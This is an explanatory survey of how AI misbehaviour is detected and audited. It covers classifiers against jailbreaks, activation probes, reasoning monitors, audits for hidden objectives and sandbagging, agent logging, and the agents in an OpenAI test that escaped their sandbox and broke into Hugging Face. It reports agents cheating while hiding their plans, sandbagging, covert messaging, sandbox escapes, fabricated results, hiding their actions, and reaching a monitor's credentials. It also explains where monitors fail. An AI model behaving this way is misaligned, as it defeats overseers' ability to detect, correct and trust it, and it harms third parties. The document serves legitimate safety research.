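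*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design, which uses separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, with three newer ones. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, so it can recognise a harmful reply that looks harmless on its own. A cascade screens every exchange with a detector that uses little compute and sends suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. The production system is a cascade whose first stage is a probe.

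Anthropic paid people to attack each system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
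| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system has the lowest discovery rate, at about 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the older design. This rate is better read as a measure of how much effort it takes to find an attack than as a miss rate, because most of the queries were steps in a search for a working attack, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it. The one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,736 hours of attempts by all participants.

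The counts are also too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the production system and the older design were equally robust, chance alone would favour the production system at least this much about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through. The paid programme found no attack on the two-stage cascade that worked fully on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find some, so a clean result depends heavily on who is attacking.

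To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the production system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table lists the older design at 0.073%, so the improvement on comparable traffic seems much smaller. Both intermediate designs refused less than the production system.

The flag rate includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Most flags could still be false. If one query in 100,000 were a real request for help with a weapon, at most one flag in 50 would be correct.

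The clearest gain is in cost. The production system adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the older design still adds about 24%.

An outsider with an account can attack the system, but only Anthropic can measure refusals on its private traffic. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's own programme, though the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, also attacked versions of the system.

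### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −3. A token with activations 3 and 1 scores $6 - 1 - 3 = 2$, which gives a probability of harm of 0.88. A token with activations 1 and 2 scores −3, which gives a probability of 0.05. Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless text.

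Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In their tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. This nearly matched the performance of a classifier that uses much more compute. None of the attackers had contributed to the classifiers' training data, but they weren't adapting their attacks to the probe.

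The probe and a text classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than either alone. Two text classifiers agreed more closely and gained less from being combined. The researchers chose the best mix of scores on the same data they used to report the result, which slightly favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations. The tests included prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens.

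| Detector | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

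The first probe misses almost every long attack because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose each harmful token scores 4, each harmless token scores −1, and an average above zero raises an alarm. A prompt with ten harmful and ten harmless tokens averages 1.5 and raises the alarm. If the same ten harmful tokens sit among 990 harmless ones, the average is −0.95 and there is no alarm.

Using the highest score over a few neighbouring tokens avoids this, since the harmful stretch scores 4 however long the prompt is. But a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one stretch in ten million does so, about 9% of harmless 900,000-token prompts will raise a false alarm. The selected probe limits both errors by taking a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens before picking the highest. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

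Kramár and colleagues summarise each detector with a weighted average of its errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The first probe missed 99% of long attacks, yet its overall error is 6.18%. The selected probe, with an overall error of 2.64%, still missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded. An auditor should therefore ask for the errors on each type of input.

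A cascade helped here too, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its measured error was lower than that of either detector alone, although the error bars are wide, and it cost roughly one fiftieth as much as using Gemini for every prompt.

Outsiders can't rerun these tests without access to Gemini's activations. They can train similar probes on a model whose weights are public, but that tests only the method, not Google's deployed probe. A probe's weights are also specific to one version of a model, so an operator should repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

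### How to measure a reasoning monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model that reads this text for signs of misbehaviour. If the office agent's reasoning includes "the gate will block this, so I'll send it by chat", the monitor can raise an alarm before the agent sends the message. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model is doing from what the monitor can see.

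Guan and colleagues published a widely used set of monitorability tests in 2025. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, the tests are of three types:

- **Intervention:** The tester changes something, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** The task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
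- **Outcome property:** The tester can measure something about the result, such as whether the code cheats on its tests, and the monitor predicts it.

The usual score, g-mean², is sensitivity multiplied by specificity, where specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25 on average, the most random guessing can achieve.

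Intervention tests are also limited because nobody can observe what the model would have done in the same run without the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint must have caused at least 40 of the 60 answers and could have caused all of them, but the counts don't show which ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore uses upper and lower bounds for the monitor's sensitivity. It also counts a case as caused by the intervention only if the outcome changed, which leaves out hints that altered the reasoning but not the answer.

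*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score, from a test suite called MonitorBench. The score is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by the minimum share that the hint must explain, and capped at 1. In the example, a monitor that flags 30 of the 60 answers scores $0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75$. A monitor that flags all 60 scores 1, even though up to 20 of its flags may be wrong, so this score needs to be reported with a false-positive rate.

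Scores also depend on the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the model under test, but mainly measures it with one monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A better monitor might extract more from the same text. The paper also discards tests in which the intervention changed behaviour in under 5% of cases, while OpenAI uses a cut-off of 10%. Scores from the two sources aren't directly comparable.

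### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, Astra scored lower than Sol for most output lengths, both when the monitor saw only the reasoning and when it also saw the actions. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only the actions.

Most of the decline occurs because Astra's reasoning is shorter. It is sometimes empty and often leaves out the evidence that a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, much of the gap disappeared, but it remained in two tests, one of destructive actions and one of health questions in which a patient states an opinion. In both, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to the intervention.

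The comparison at equal length helps explain the decline, but an operator can choose the level of reasoning effort, not the length. At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test of its reasoning.

OpenAI also warns that the scores may overstate the improvement on actions. Some of the improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often mention the hint they relied on. But in one test, Sol's lower score came mostly from two missed cases, and in another, Astra scored higher because it hid a forbidden data transfer less skilfully. Some of the outcome tests OpenAI reports have as few as three real cases, so a single miss lowers measured sensitivity by 33 percentage points.

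The decline makes a more encouraging result harder to interpret. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulation, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to be less than half as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's. That seems unlikely, since many of the serious cases, such as deleting data without permission, are visible in the actions. Reduced sensitivity could still explain part of the lower count, and planting the same known violations in both models' runs would help show how much.

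OpenAI found that Astra can also sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, and that it has more control over what its reasoning contains. Such control is a warning sign, but measuring it can't replace a direct test of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship between them varied with the instruction and the type of monitorability test.

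Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's design lets it do part of its reasoning internally, without putting it into words. OpenAI researchers criticised the original news report as alarmist and said they had limited the use of this design. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the change in Astra's control over its reasoning. This leaves open whether architecture contributed to the shorter reasoning.

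OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Outsiders have much less access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. It could not see Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 and could not have checked the decline that OpenAI reported.

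### Why training against a monitor can hide the behaviour

A developer with a working monitor may be tempted to penalise the model whenever the monitor flags it. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its code passes the tests and loses 2 points if the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. On a hard task, honest attempts pass 20% of the time.

| What the model does | Average reward |
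|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | −1 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 |

Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. Here that is cheating without writing down the plan, because the written plan is penalized. The number of alarms falls to zero and the monitor seems to have solved the problem, but the model cheats on every task.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can make a sign of a behaviour much rarer without removing the behaviour. The researchers gave models hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and found that the models often confessed when asked. Further training against confession made confessions much rarer, but the models still showed the behaviours more strongly than a model given none of this training. However, the researchers wanted the behaviours to survive and included examples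 of them in the further training, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen by accident.

The same problem can affect a probe or classifier if developers use its output as a training signal. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning. An outsider can't verify this from the model's output, so an auditor should ask which detectors influenced training. A developer can also keep one monitor out of training and measure the behaviour directly, for example by checking whether the code works.

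### Blind audits of models with planted objectives

In a blind audit, auditors receive a model with a planted behaviour and have to find out what it is. This tests the whole investigation, rather than one detector at a time as in the experiments above. In the first prominent example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. With so few teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

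*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task that included innocent models. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm that they still had the ability. The other three had distracting habits but performed normally.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. Calling every model innocent would have got three right. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also flagged innocent models with habits such as overusing double negatives.

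In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. The method therefore seems better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

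AuditBench covers more cases by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. It has 56 models, made by planting 14 behaviours in four ways. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
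| Chat and changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on those trained most strongly against confession. Some tools produced false leads, which the agent followed. The agent also neglected some tools that worked well, such as a basic text-continuation tool that it didn't use in two thirds of the runs where it was available. A stronger agent might use the same tools better.

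The method used to plant a behaviour affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so these figures are sensitivities, measured under a lenient success rule. The benchmark can't be used to estimate how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

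Planted cases may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations, which a problem that emerged gradually in ordinary training might not. Taylor and colleagues note that their planted cases could be harder to find, because they trained sandbagging directly into their models, which never had to plan it in their reasoning, where a monitor might have seen it. Their cases are closer to sandbagging that a dishonest developer trains in than to sandbagging that arises by accident. Both studies rely mainly on one base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

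For this reason, an audit team's success rate on planted cases shouldn't be read as its chance of finding a natural problem. The rate is more useful for comparing tools and exposing weak ones, provided the cases include models with no planted problem and several methods of planting. Both groups have published their models, so outsiders can repeat this work more easily than most tests of commercial classifiers or monitors. However, anyone who has read the answers can't audit the same models blind, so a new team needs fresh cases or auditors who haven't seen the old cases.

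## Surveys of what deployed and public systems record

A detector needs a trace, so its usefulness to a firm depends on what the firm's agents record. Several groups have surveyed what existing systems record, relying mostly on source code, product documentation and public reports of failures because outsiders can rarely see a commercial system's logs.

### Security flaws as a proxy

Nian and colleagues scanned the source code of six open-source projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, Generative Agents and MLAgentBench. They used Agent Audit, a program that members of their group built to look for insecure patterns. It produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model, such as a tool that passes the model's text straight to the command line.

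These findings measure security rather than logging, and a secure agent may still keep no log. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, so code that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is convincing for flaws that let one agent pose as another, because they make the names in the log unreliable. It is less convincing for unchecked input, because a harness can log a dangerous command word for word.

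The scan found supply-chain risks, which come from unverified outside code, in all six projects, including OpenHands. But in a separate review, Ng and colleagues credit OpenHands with structured logs and with records of its test runs, file changes and tool outputs.

The count of 617 is also uncertain, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it marked 615 of its own 680 findings (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these reflected OpenClaw's deliberate policy of trusting its plugins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. Nian and colleagues describe the six-project scan as a conservative lower bound, but a count of unconfirmed warnings can also be too high.

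In OpenClaw, an add-on instructed the agent to change a memory file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. An auditor who has only the trace of a later session might see the agent misbehave without finding the cause.

### What twelve systems capture

Ng and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 11 deployed products and tools, most of them for writing software, and one benchmark harness. They rated each system "yes", "partial" or "no" for each of six kinds of evidence. A structured log has fixed fields that a program can read, and a completion gate requires evidence before a task counts as done.

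| Evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| File changes | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Structured log | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Test runs | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Screenshots | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Completion gate | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Two systems have a full completion gate. OSWorld, a benchmark harness, checks the result of each task by running a program. GitHub Copilot's coding agent, the only deployed product of the two, relies largely on automatic checks that the software's developers have set up, so its gate offers little protection in a project with few tests.

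Most of the other systems save useful evidence but leave the user to check it. That may be enough when a programmer reads every change before accepting it, but it is much riskier when an agent works in the background.

The review's main weakness is that it scores documented behaviour, which may differ from what the software does. The 12 systems aren't a random sample, so "2 of 12" doesn't estimate how common completion gates are. The review has no column for approvals, retries, delegation or protection against tampering, although the trace format Ng and colleagues propose includes human approvals and a hash chain.

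### What users of thirty agents can see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The team had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields. They invited the developers to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

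Ten agents show their reasoning and detailed traces of their actions, and another six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone can monitor individual runs of many enterprise agents, the category closest to an office agent that sends email.

Information about safety mechanisms was even scarcer. The researchers found documentation of sandboxing for nine agents and of third-party testing for three. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 had no public information. The share of empty fields was 66% for enterprise agents and 44% for chat agents.

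A field marked "None found" doesn't prove that a mechanism is missing, because the index uses that label when the researchers found no public information. It uses "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. The field on traces describes what a user can see, not what the vendor stores. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the entry lists summarised reasoning and a to-do list. Ng and colleagues list a structured log, file changes and tool outputs for the same product. Both descriptions can be correct, because Claude Code also writes a transcript to a file.

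### Tools that record agents

Many firms use separate software, known as observability tools, to record their agents' activity. Wang et al. (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, compare these tools on six features: logs, traces, and four types of metrics (system, cost, document retrieval and performance). *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes a similar market, in which most tools collect metrics, logs and traces and add functions such as evaluation and prompt optimisation. These features help developers fix faults and control costs. Wang et al.'s six features don't show whether a tool can record an approval or detect a deleted entry.

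Some tools can record more than such comparisons suggest. Zhang and colleagues used Langfuse, an open-source observability tool, to record the agents in their experiments on planted faults. The traces had separate entries for guardrail decisions and for handoffs between agents. A firm that lacks these records may therefore only need to reconfigure software it already has.

Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, provides much less. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) finds that developers can retrieve only recent log entries, with no searchable history or traces of execution paths. If a customer complains about an agent's email a month later, the relevant entries may be gone unless the developer saved a copy elsewhere. The study covers only one platform, so it doesn't show how common these limits are.

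### Approvals, retries, delegation and integrity

Nian and colleagues write that current traces rarely mark retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate phases. They find tamper protection in only two of the approaches they compared. But they judged research papers against their own framework and did not inspect a sample of commercial logs. Their conclusion is plausible, but the available surveys don't show how many deployed products lack these records.

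| Record | Nearest figure from the AI Agent Index | What remains uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations, and four browser agents ask before high-risk steps | Agents that store who approved an action and what that person saw |
| Retries | None | Agents that log a blocked attempt and link it to the next one |
| Delegation | Six of 30 agents support a common protocol for communication between agents | Agents that record the full chain from the user to the action |
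| Integrity | One of 30 agents signs its web requests | Agents with a tamper-evident log |

These records are technically possible. The Aegis firewall, for example, logs blocked, held and approved calls as distinct states. It records delegation less completely, logging which agent made a call but only part of the chain of requests behind it.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains why an investigator can't easily reconstruct that chain. Suppose two employees give tasks to the same agent at 10:00 and 10:01. The agent starts a helper for each task, and both helpers try to send an email at 10:02. One attempt fails, and a retry succeeds at 10:03. If the log contains only times and tool names, nobody can tell which employee's task led to the 10:03 email.

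The solution is to create an identifier when the employee delegates the task and attach it to every later call, including retries. If a helper delegates part of the work, the new identifier must link to the original. The log must also mark any part of the chain it doesn't cover. Existing standards help only partly. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for traces, can carry such identifiers but doesn't define how to create or link them. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which standardises the fields in security logs, includes delegation only as an optional note.

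ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the index that signs its web requests. A website can check the signature to confirm where a request came from, so its log can serve as a second record of what the agent did. Six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. This makes a website's log much less useful to an investigator, who may not be able to tell the agent's visits from a person's.

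### What vendors may log in private

A vendor may record far more than its documentation describes. For example, OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in external deployment, which requires data that users may never see. Records may also be less complete than a customer would expect. SWE-agent saves a trace of each run, but Dai and colleagues found that some traces omitted the model's rejected replies.

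Even accurate documentation may leave out details that matter in a dispute, such as how long the vendor keeps a log, which employees can change it, and whether the customer can get a copy. Customers who run open source software themselves can find some of these details in the code, but the code doesn't show how a hosting company has configured the same software.

A customer could learn more before buying a product by using a trial account to trigger a blocked action, a retry, an approval and a delegated task, then asking the vendor for the records of all four. Staufer and colleagues explored some products through accounts and demonstrations but did not test how the agents behaved. A survey that ran this test on 30 products would give much better evidence about logging than another review of documentation, though vendors might prepare unusually complete records for a trial.

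### Failures collected from public reports

Ng and colleagues also collected 32 cases in which a model or agent wrongly claimed that its work was correct or complete. For each case, they required a dated public incident, a claim of success, known facts that contradicted the claim, and two independent sources. They count 31 as core cases and keep one separate because Amazon disputes that AI caused the incident. In 13 of the 32 cases, the output was invented, as when a lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that didn't exist. In another eight, the work was broken.

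For each case, the researchers identified the smallest piece of evidence that should have been required before anyone accepted the claim.

| Required evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| A citation that matches its source | 8 |
| A captured log | 8 |
| A test run | 7 |
| A person's approval | 5 |
| The state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

This is a useful starting list for a completion gate, but the gate acts too late to prevent a database from being deleted. That takes an earlier safeguard, such as a permission check. The collection also contains only failures, so it can't show how much honest work the gate would reject.

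Ng and colleagues surveyed 52 safety incidents involving AI agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026. They asked whether a harness with several layers of protection, such as permission gates, sandboxes and output filters, could have stopped each one. They judged 40 fully preventable and 11 partly preventable. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's internal goals.

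The figure of 40 out of 52, or 77%, depends heavily on the researchers knowing how each incident had happened and assuming that the safeguard would work. Real gates and classifiers miss some attacks, and a firm has to choose them before it knows which attack is coming. The researchers also didn't examine how many incidents a better-trained model would have avoided. A model that never invents court decisions would have prevented the false citations too. So the result shows that one can imagine a suitable safeguard for most of these incidents, but not that harnesses work better than training.

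Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the survey shows a recurring pattern but doesn't prove what caused each incident. They have a stake in the result, since their paper argues for putting safety in the harness. But they released their coding decisions, so other researchers can rate the same cases independently.

Collections drawn from public reports are also biased toward conspicuous failures. Suppose agents cause 100 conspicuous failures, such as deleted databases, and 100 quiet ones, such as wrong figures in a report. If the public learns of 30 conspicuous failures and 3 quiet ones, conspicuous failures would make up 91% of a collection of the public cases but only half of all failures. Since a permission gate can stop a deletion more easily than a wrong figure, the collection would make gates seem more effective than they are. Both of Ng and colleagues' collections also overrepresent incidents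 covered in English.

### Incidents inside developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents included sandbox escapes, agents gaining permissions they weren't supposed to have, and fabricated results.

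This access reduces the bias towards incidents that become public, but the count still depends on what each developer noticed and shared. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its agents behave better. Readers also can't calculate a failure rate from the 44 incidents without knowing how many runs the developers examined. The count isn't comparable with Ng and colleagues' 52, because their survey covers a decade and includes language models that weren't acting as agents.

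Some of the 44 incidents involved agents that tried to hide what they had done. A developer that relied on its agents' own accounts could easily have missed these incidents, and METR would then not have counted them.

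## What incident reports show about signals and records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff and tools had detected parts of the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in, but the tests continued or soon resumed. Both companies have published accounts, and outside researchers have read the agents' traces. This evidence shows which signals existed, who saw them and how they responded.

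The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. It switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted, and they misused it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with the research group Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

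### Seven signals in eight weeks

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. The times for Hugging Face's detection come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and METR.

| Date | Signal | Who or what raised it | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses a message board, and agents reach the internet | A team at OpenAI | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board | About two weeks after the first message |
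| June 27 | A sweep of network ports | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop | About a day after agents gain administrator rights in Artifactory |
| July 5 | Artifactory has stopped working | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Responders find the intrusion and rebuild Artifactory; testing resumes on July 7 | Nine days after agents gain those rights |
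| By July 13 | Related anomalies in security data | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | About two days after they first extract its data |
| July 16 | A public notice of the break-in | Hugging Face | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data | Three days after Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Responders begin stopping the test five and a half hours later | Eight days after agents first run commands at Hugging Face |
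| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI's responders | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two compare evidence | Nine days after agents first run commands at Hugging Face |

Hugging Face found the intrusion through anomaly detection. It used a language model to sort its security data, and several related signals together revealed the attack. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend paging had been too slow.

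OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. OpenAI states that this activity played no part in the earlier break-in. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials in an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

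The match needed records from both companies. On July 16, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked anyone. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after July 13, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

The alert on July 19 was also early enough to prevent much of what followed. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, the agents gained full control of an underlying server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but an intruder who can get a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with it.

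OpenAI's public account became less flattering over time. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI did not mention the signals from May, June and early July. Those became public in August, when OpenAI conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Where detection broke down

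From July 7, when testing resumed, to July 19, OpenAI's timeline lists no alert from its own tools, even though the agents left plenty of evidence. They put more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a company outside their task. OpenAI had focused its reasoning monitors on internal coding work, so they did not cover research runs like these.

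OpenAI's three automatic alerts all came from side effects: a port sweep, an outage and some odd identity calls. None came from a signature designed to detect agents communicating without permission. Even a crude signature might have worked. METR obtained a copy of the part of Artifactory's cache that held the main board, which contained about 20 million entries. Excluding the messages, METR estimates from a quick inspection of a sample that under 5% of the entries looked like ordinary use. A weekly check of 50 random entries would probably have raised questions.

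The sighting in late May did not reach the leaders responsible for the response on July 5. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they were unaware of the message board. The on-call staff who investigated the June 27 alert had also found the board by then, so at least two groups inside OpenAI had seen it before the leaders decided how to respond to the outage.

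On June 27, people who could act on the signal received it but misjudged it. They correctly traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move around the network, but they still advised that the test did not need to stop. A port sweep is a weak signature during a hacking test because an agent that follows the rules may scan ports too. Traffic from a sandbox to any machine other than its assigned target would have distinguished permitted hacking from an escape much better.

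On July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over Artifactory. They treated this mainly as a security flaw. They removed a shared password, blocked the known route and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. These steps were sensible, but they didn't change what the agents were trying to do. Within 47 hours of the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again.

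OpenAI discovered some failures only after the incident, when it reviewed the reasoning from millions of past runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run behind the research model. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place that held it and copied it. The grader, which was the detector for cheating in that task, recorded a success, and the agent earned a reward.

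During the clean-up, staff had reported by July 23 that all work involving this family of research models had stopped, but six days later OpenAI found another version still running.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 traces (METR calls them transcripts) that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

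OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, its response and its planned fixes. METR's report therefore can't establish why nobody acted on the early signals, which is the most important question for judging OpenAI's monitoring.

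OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim excerpts of reasoning to thirty. In return, METR could state whether the removals affected its conclusions, and it says they did not, except where the text notes otherwise. METR also admits that it tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone.

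The investigators' most useful step was testing whether their data was complete. On the first two visits they had about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They picked random messages from the board and looked in the traces for the agent that had written each one. Most of the agents that had written about Hugging Face were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

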